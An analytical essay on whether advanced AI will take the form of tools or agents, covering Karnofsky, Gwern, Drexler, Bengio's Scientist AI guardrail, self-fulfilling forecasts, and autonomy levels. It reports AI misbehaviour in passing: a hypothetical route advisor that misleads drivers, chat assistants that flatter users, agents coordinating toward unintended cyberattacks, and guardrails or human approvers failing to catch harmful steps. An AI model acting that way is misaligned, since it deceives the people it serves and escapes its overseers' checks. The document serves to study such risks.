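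Gwern finds similar choices at every level of an AI system. A program can choose which part of a picture to study closely, how long to work on a question, which examples to train on, and how to design its successor. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself. A robot arm could hardly learn to grip from records of random movements, because almost none of them would include a successful grip. It has to try its best guess, see what happens and try again.

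But most of these choices have nothing to do with the outside world. A program that decides which part of a photograph to study is no more dangerous than one that studies the whole photograph. AlphaGo's games against itself took place inside a computer. So the argument gives developers good reason to build systems that direct their own calculations, but such systems don't need goals about what happens to people.

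Learning by acting on the world is different. If Atlas sent some drivers down a new road to find out how fast it is, it would be choosing reports for their effects, and some drivers would get worse advice. Karnofsky answered that a tool could report which data would help and let people collect it. Similarly, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a system that predicts probabilities can help to design experiments without being an agent. That would work for the chemist's ten tests but not for a robot arm that needs millions of attempts, unless the arm could practise in a simulation.

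Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are never worse than tools. An agent can always choose only to report, so it can match any tool, and it can do better whenever acting helps. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is pointless, and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploring. The proof also defines success by the agent's own goal. By the same reasoning, a surgeon who may operate without consent does at least as well as one who may not, because she can always ask first. But patients want surgeons to need their consent in case a surgeon's idea of success differs from theirs.

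### Services in place of one agent

The engineer Eric Drexler reached the opposite conclusion about the economics in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). As Gwern summarises it, Drexler accepts that agency has benefits but argues that tools for narrow areas will still outcompete agents. On this view, general intelligence could take the form of a comprehensive set of AI services. Someone who wants a bridge might use one service to survey the river, another to design the bridge and a third to look for faults in the design, and none of these services would need to have the goal of getting the bridge built.

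Narrow services have practical advantages. A program that only checks bridges is easier to test than one that might do anything, and customers don't have to pay for abilities they don't use. A service can also stop when its job is done, so it has little reason to protect itself or gather resources.

Language models do not fit the "narrow" part of this, since a single model can now translate, write software and plan a trip. They fit the rest better, because people mostly use them for separate jobs. The services are also less reassuring if somebody connects them to each other and to a fleet of building machines, since a system made of tools can itself be an agent, like the share-trading program with its calculator.

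### Training a system to explain

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the pioneers of modern AI, wants to build a highly capable, general-purpose tool that he calls "Scientist AI". In the 2025 proposal he wrote with colleagues, a world model produces theories to explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Researchers could consult the system directly or use it as a guardrail, asking how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

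In summer 2026, LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in June 2025, published its main theoretical result, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. In it, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect such a system to have no goals about the world. They start from how companies now train language models. The models learn to imitate people, who have drives such as self-preservation, and then developers reward them for answers that people approve of. Either stage could produce goals that nobody intended.

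To avoid imitation, they would label the training data. Suppose Nudge's screen shows a driver that route A takes 20 minutes. A system trained to continue text would learn that "20 minutes" often follows "route A takes". The data for Scientist AI would record only that the screen showed this time. The system would have to estimate separately, from all the evidence, how likely it is that route A takes 20 minutes. It might conclude that the route takes 30 minutes and that the program understated the time to get the driver to take it.

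To avoid rewarding influence, Bengio and colleagues would train what they call a "disinterested" system. It would learn from a fixed set of data and never be scored by what happens when people use its predictions. Developers also couldn't pick the version that had done best in use, which is how Atlas's developers accidentally turned it into Nudge. If the system had to search the web or use other software, a separate program that people can inspect would handle those actions.

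### How likely training is to go wrong

Training without a reward for influence might still produce a dangerous system by accident. The main theorem in the 2026 paper limits the chance of this:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

A predictor is dangerous, roughly, if using it behind its guardrail would raise the risk of some specified harm above a set limit. If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, R is the largest fraction of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this fraction. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

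The argument that R is tiny concerns harms that take many steps. Suppose an agent has a 20-step plan to poison a reservoir, and a guardrail must approve every step. If the guardrail has a 1 in 100 chance of wrongly approving each step, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it approves all 20 is 1 in 10^40. But mistakes often have a common cause. A guardrail that wrongly classified a certain chemical as harmless might therefore approve every step. The theorem allows for this because R counts such predictors too, but R may then be much larger than the calculation suggests.

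Bengio and colleagues argue that C is probably small, since nothing in the training rewards danger. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on C. A network might, for instance, learn to predict well by developing an internal planner with its own goal. They reply that such a planner would either show up in the explanations the system has to give or require a sustained, coordinated pattern of errors. They admit that knowledge the system can't put into words might escape this check.

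The result is theoretical. It lists what an algorithm for telling claims from facts in ordinary text must do, but does not provide one. It also does not cover misuse, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) gives the public a fair description of the result, calling it a mathematical case for safety "under clearly stated conditions".

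LawZero now has more money and computing power to test the design. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to help train and evaluate core parts of Scientist AI at scale. Canada and Germany are funding the next phase of the work with C$300 million, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

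A system that only makes predictions can still affect what it predicts. Suppose it publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the published figure is 50% or less, savers stay calm and the chance of failure is 10%. If it is higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 99%. So there are two accurate forecasts, 10% and 99%.

Now suppose developers keep whichever version of the system turns out to be most accurate in use. They score each forecast by its squared error, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it doesn't:

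- Forecast of 10%: 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09
- Forecast of 99%: 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099

The version that causes the panic has about one-ninth the average error, so the developers would keep it. Scientist AI's training rules out this kind of selection and so solves the worst part of the problem, but somebody still has to decide which of the two accurate forecasts to publish.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking what would happen in an imagined world where the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. If savers would otherwise stay calm, the answer is 10%, and publishing it does no harm. But publishing the answer can also make it wrong. Suppose drivers will avoid a road if the forecast chance of a jam is above 50%, and will otherwise fill it, as they would with no forecast. The real chance of a jam is 10% if they avoid the road and 80% if they fill it. The system would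 announce 80%, the drivers would stay away, and the real chance would be 10%.

The 2026 paper proposes a different solution. The predictor estimates what would follow from publishing each possible forecast, and the separate program chooses among the forecasts by rules that people have written and checked. Under a rule to choose the less harmful forecast, the program would select 10% for the bank. No forecast is accurate for the road, so the program could publish the one with the smallest error. That forecast is 50%, and the real chance after publishing it would be 80%.

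This is a sensible division of labour, but the predictor and the program together choose an output because of its expected results, so the combination is an agent in the strict sense. Bengio and colleagues don't deny this, since they aim to put any agency where people can see it. They also say that their guarantees don't stop anyone from using the predictor inside an agent. Someone who had the predictor without its guardrail could attach a program like Tallinn's "master", which would query it for actions and carry them out. So keeping the predictor free of goals would not be enough to stop people from building dangerous agents with it.

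### One language model in two roles

Developers already build agents from question-answering systems in much this way. In a chat window, a programmer can paste an error message and ask a language model what has gone wrong. The model suggests changing one line, and she decides whether to do it. A language agent can use exactly the same model, with the same parameters:

1. A surrounding program sends the model the task and a list of commands it can request, such as opening a file or running a test.
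2. The model produces text. If the text contains a command, the program carries it out.
3. The program adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the model reports that it has finished or runs out of time.

This is close to replacing "display the plan" with "execute the plan", but the model also gets feedback, so if a change doesn't fix the error, it can try another. The commands needn't be about code. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) mentions that Anthropic enabled Claude 3.5 to view screenshots, move a cursor and click.

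Karnofsky's definitions fit such systems badly because both his tool and his agent calculate how to maximize some quantity P, and nobody writes down a P for a language agent. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a 2023 online discussion, one participant expects that a robot controlled by a language model, if told to fill a cauldron, would do so without flooding the room and would stop if asked. Earlier writers had expected even this request to be very hard to specify safely. Another participant suggests that the model manages it because imitating people has taught it what they mean.

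The two roles also affect each other through training. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* describes how developers give models maths and coding problems and reward the series of actions that leads to a solution. A model trained this way may also behave differently in the chat window. When developers reward chat answers that people like, they select answers for their effect on the reader. Like Atlas, a chat assistant only displays text, but it may flatter the user the way Nudge misleads the driver.

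### How Karnofsky's prediction has turned out

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual job a person can. This view looked reasonable for about a decade. ChatGPT, which appeared in 2022, answered questions on almost any subject and left people to act on the answers.

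Participants in the 2023 discussion were already divided. One credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI so early, but thought Gwern's prediction was proving the better one, because people were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could. Later reports make that judgment harder to dismiss as premature. TIME reported in 2025 that OpenAI and Google were investing heavily in agents, which they hoped would become virtual employees. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio said in January 2026 that most leading laboratories were still betting on agents because of the prospect of quick profits and lower costs.

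By late 2026 agents are an ordinary consumer product. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #188* that OpenAI's Pro subscription now includes Dots, an always-on agent. The post also says that OpenAI had to withdraw a planned model because of alignment failures, so the company is selling agents while it still has trouble controlling its newest systems. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites an older prediction that society would reject autonomous agents until someone could make them safe, and concludes that the prediction hasn't come true.

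Karnofsky expected the tool version to be the normal one, even if he might say that he was recommending what researchers should plan for and not forecasting what companies would sell. So far he has been wrong. He was right, though, that developers can usually offer a tool version, since the model inside an agent can also just answer questions. Whether a tool could be an AGI is still open, and LawZero is working on the assumption that it could.

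Gwern's economic argument explains most of this, but there is also some evidence for the learning argument. TIME credits training by reward with large gains in programming and scientific reasoning, and reports that the best score on one test of real software problems rose from 2% to 71.7% during 2024. Other things changed that year too, so training by reward may not explain all of the improvement. The gains in scientific reasoning are more interesting here because they suggest that rewarding a model for choosing actions well can make it better at answering questions.

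### Degrees instead of two kinds

Since one model can serve as a tool or an agent, many researchers now treat agency as a matter of degree. Even LawZero's Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues do so in an overview of Scientist AI. They say that agency depends on what a system can do, how far it pursues goals and how intelligent it is, each of which varies by degree. They want to increase intelligence and limit the other two.

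Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions of an agent from computer science and find four dimensions in them: how far a system can act without outside direction (autonomy), how much it can affect its surroundings (efficacy), how complex its goals are, and how wide a range of areas it can work in. They use these dimensions to profile real systems, including AlphaGo and a self-driving car.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use a single scale based on what the user does. They illustrate it with one agent that has the same model, the same software and the same request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

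- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans and does the work. The agent suggests searches and summarises reports when she wants help.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** They share the plan and divide up the tasks, and she can take over any of the agent's work.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent plans and works, but asks for her views along the way.
- **Level 4, approver.** The agent contacts her only when it needs something like a password or permission for an important step.
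- **Level 5, observer.** The agent writes the whole report. She can watch or switch it off, but can't guide it.

A chat assistant without access to other software and a coding agent asked to fix a fault in a program might compare as follows:

| | Chat assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Low: it waits for each message | Higher: it takes many steps without guidance |
| Efficacy | Low: it affects things only through its reader | Higher: it changes files and runs programs |
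| Goal complexity | Usually low: one answer at a time | Higher: it has to find the fault, fix it and test the result |
| Generality | High: it can discuss almost anything | Lower, if its developers restrict it to code |
| User's role | Operator (level 1) | Approver (level 4), if it asks only before installing the change |

The chat assistant is more general, but the coding agent is ahead on every other quality, so there is no single way to rank them. Generality also seems to have little to do with being an agent. AlphaGo, for example, could only play Go, but it looked ahead and chose moves based on their likely results.

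The levels are more useful for deciding how to control a system. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level separately from its ability, so a very capable agent can still ask before every step. They propose that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and that developers renew the certificate whenever they give it new software. Limiting an agent's level in this way could keep AI close to the form of a tool, even without an agreed definition of a tool.

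But Gwern's argument about slow people applies here too. A company that raises its coding agent from level 2 to level 4 saves its programmers time every day, and a certificate will hold only if someone enforces it. Feng and colleagues also worry that approvers will stop paying attention and agree to everything, which would leave an agent at level 4 on paper with nobody checking it.

### Whether people's purposes make every AI a tool

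Some critics think all this talk of agents is a mistake. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that every existing AI system is a tool, roughly as follows:

1. An agent must have its own intention and an internal picture of the situation. It must also make a conscious decision, be able to act otherwise, and bear responsibility.
2. People set the purposes of AI systems from outside.
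3. The systems behave deterministically, except where developers have added random settings or something has gone wrong.
4. So AI systems have no agency in any meaningful sense.

Rehak's practical concern is that calling a program an agent diverts attention from the companies that build and use it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reject the first step for their purposes. They point out that a robot can cross a room and carry out complicated tasks there without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the view that machines can't have true intentions, but use "intention" broadly, for whatever prompts an action. These replies only partly address Rehak's argument, since he could agree that such machines exist and still refuse to call them agents. If agency requires consciousness, the way a coding agent chooses its commands wouldn't prove him wrong.

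The second step is weaker, because a taxi driver who goes wherever his passengers ask is still an agent. People do set purposes for AI systems, but the systems don't always keep to them. Bengio writes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents in recent incidents coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. Rehak would presumably call these design errors. That may be so, but an engineer trying to prevent the next attack still needs to know what goal the system was pursuing.

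His third step doesn't help much either, because people would still make decisions even if human brains turned out to follow fixed laws with some randomness added. As for the internal picture in step 1, the experiments on model preferences found that language models' internal activity carries information about how they will rank outcomes, though it isn't clear how the models use that information.

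The point about responsibility is good, but it doesn't depend on Rehak's other points. A firm is often liable for what its employees do at work, even though they aren't tools. If a company's coding agent deletes a customer's files, the customer can hold the company responsible without deciding whether the program is an agent.
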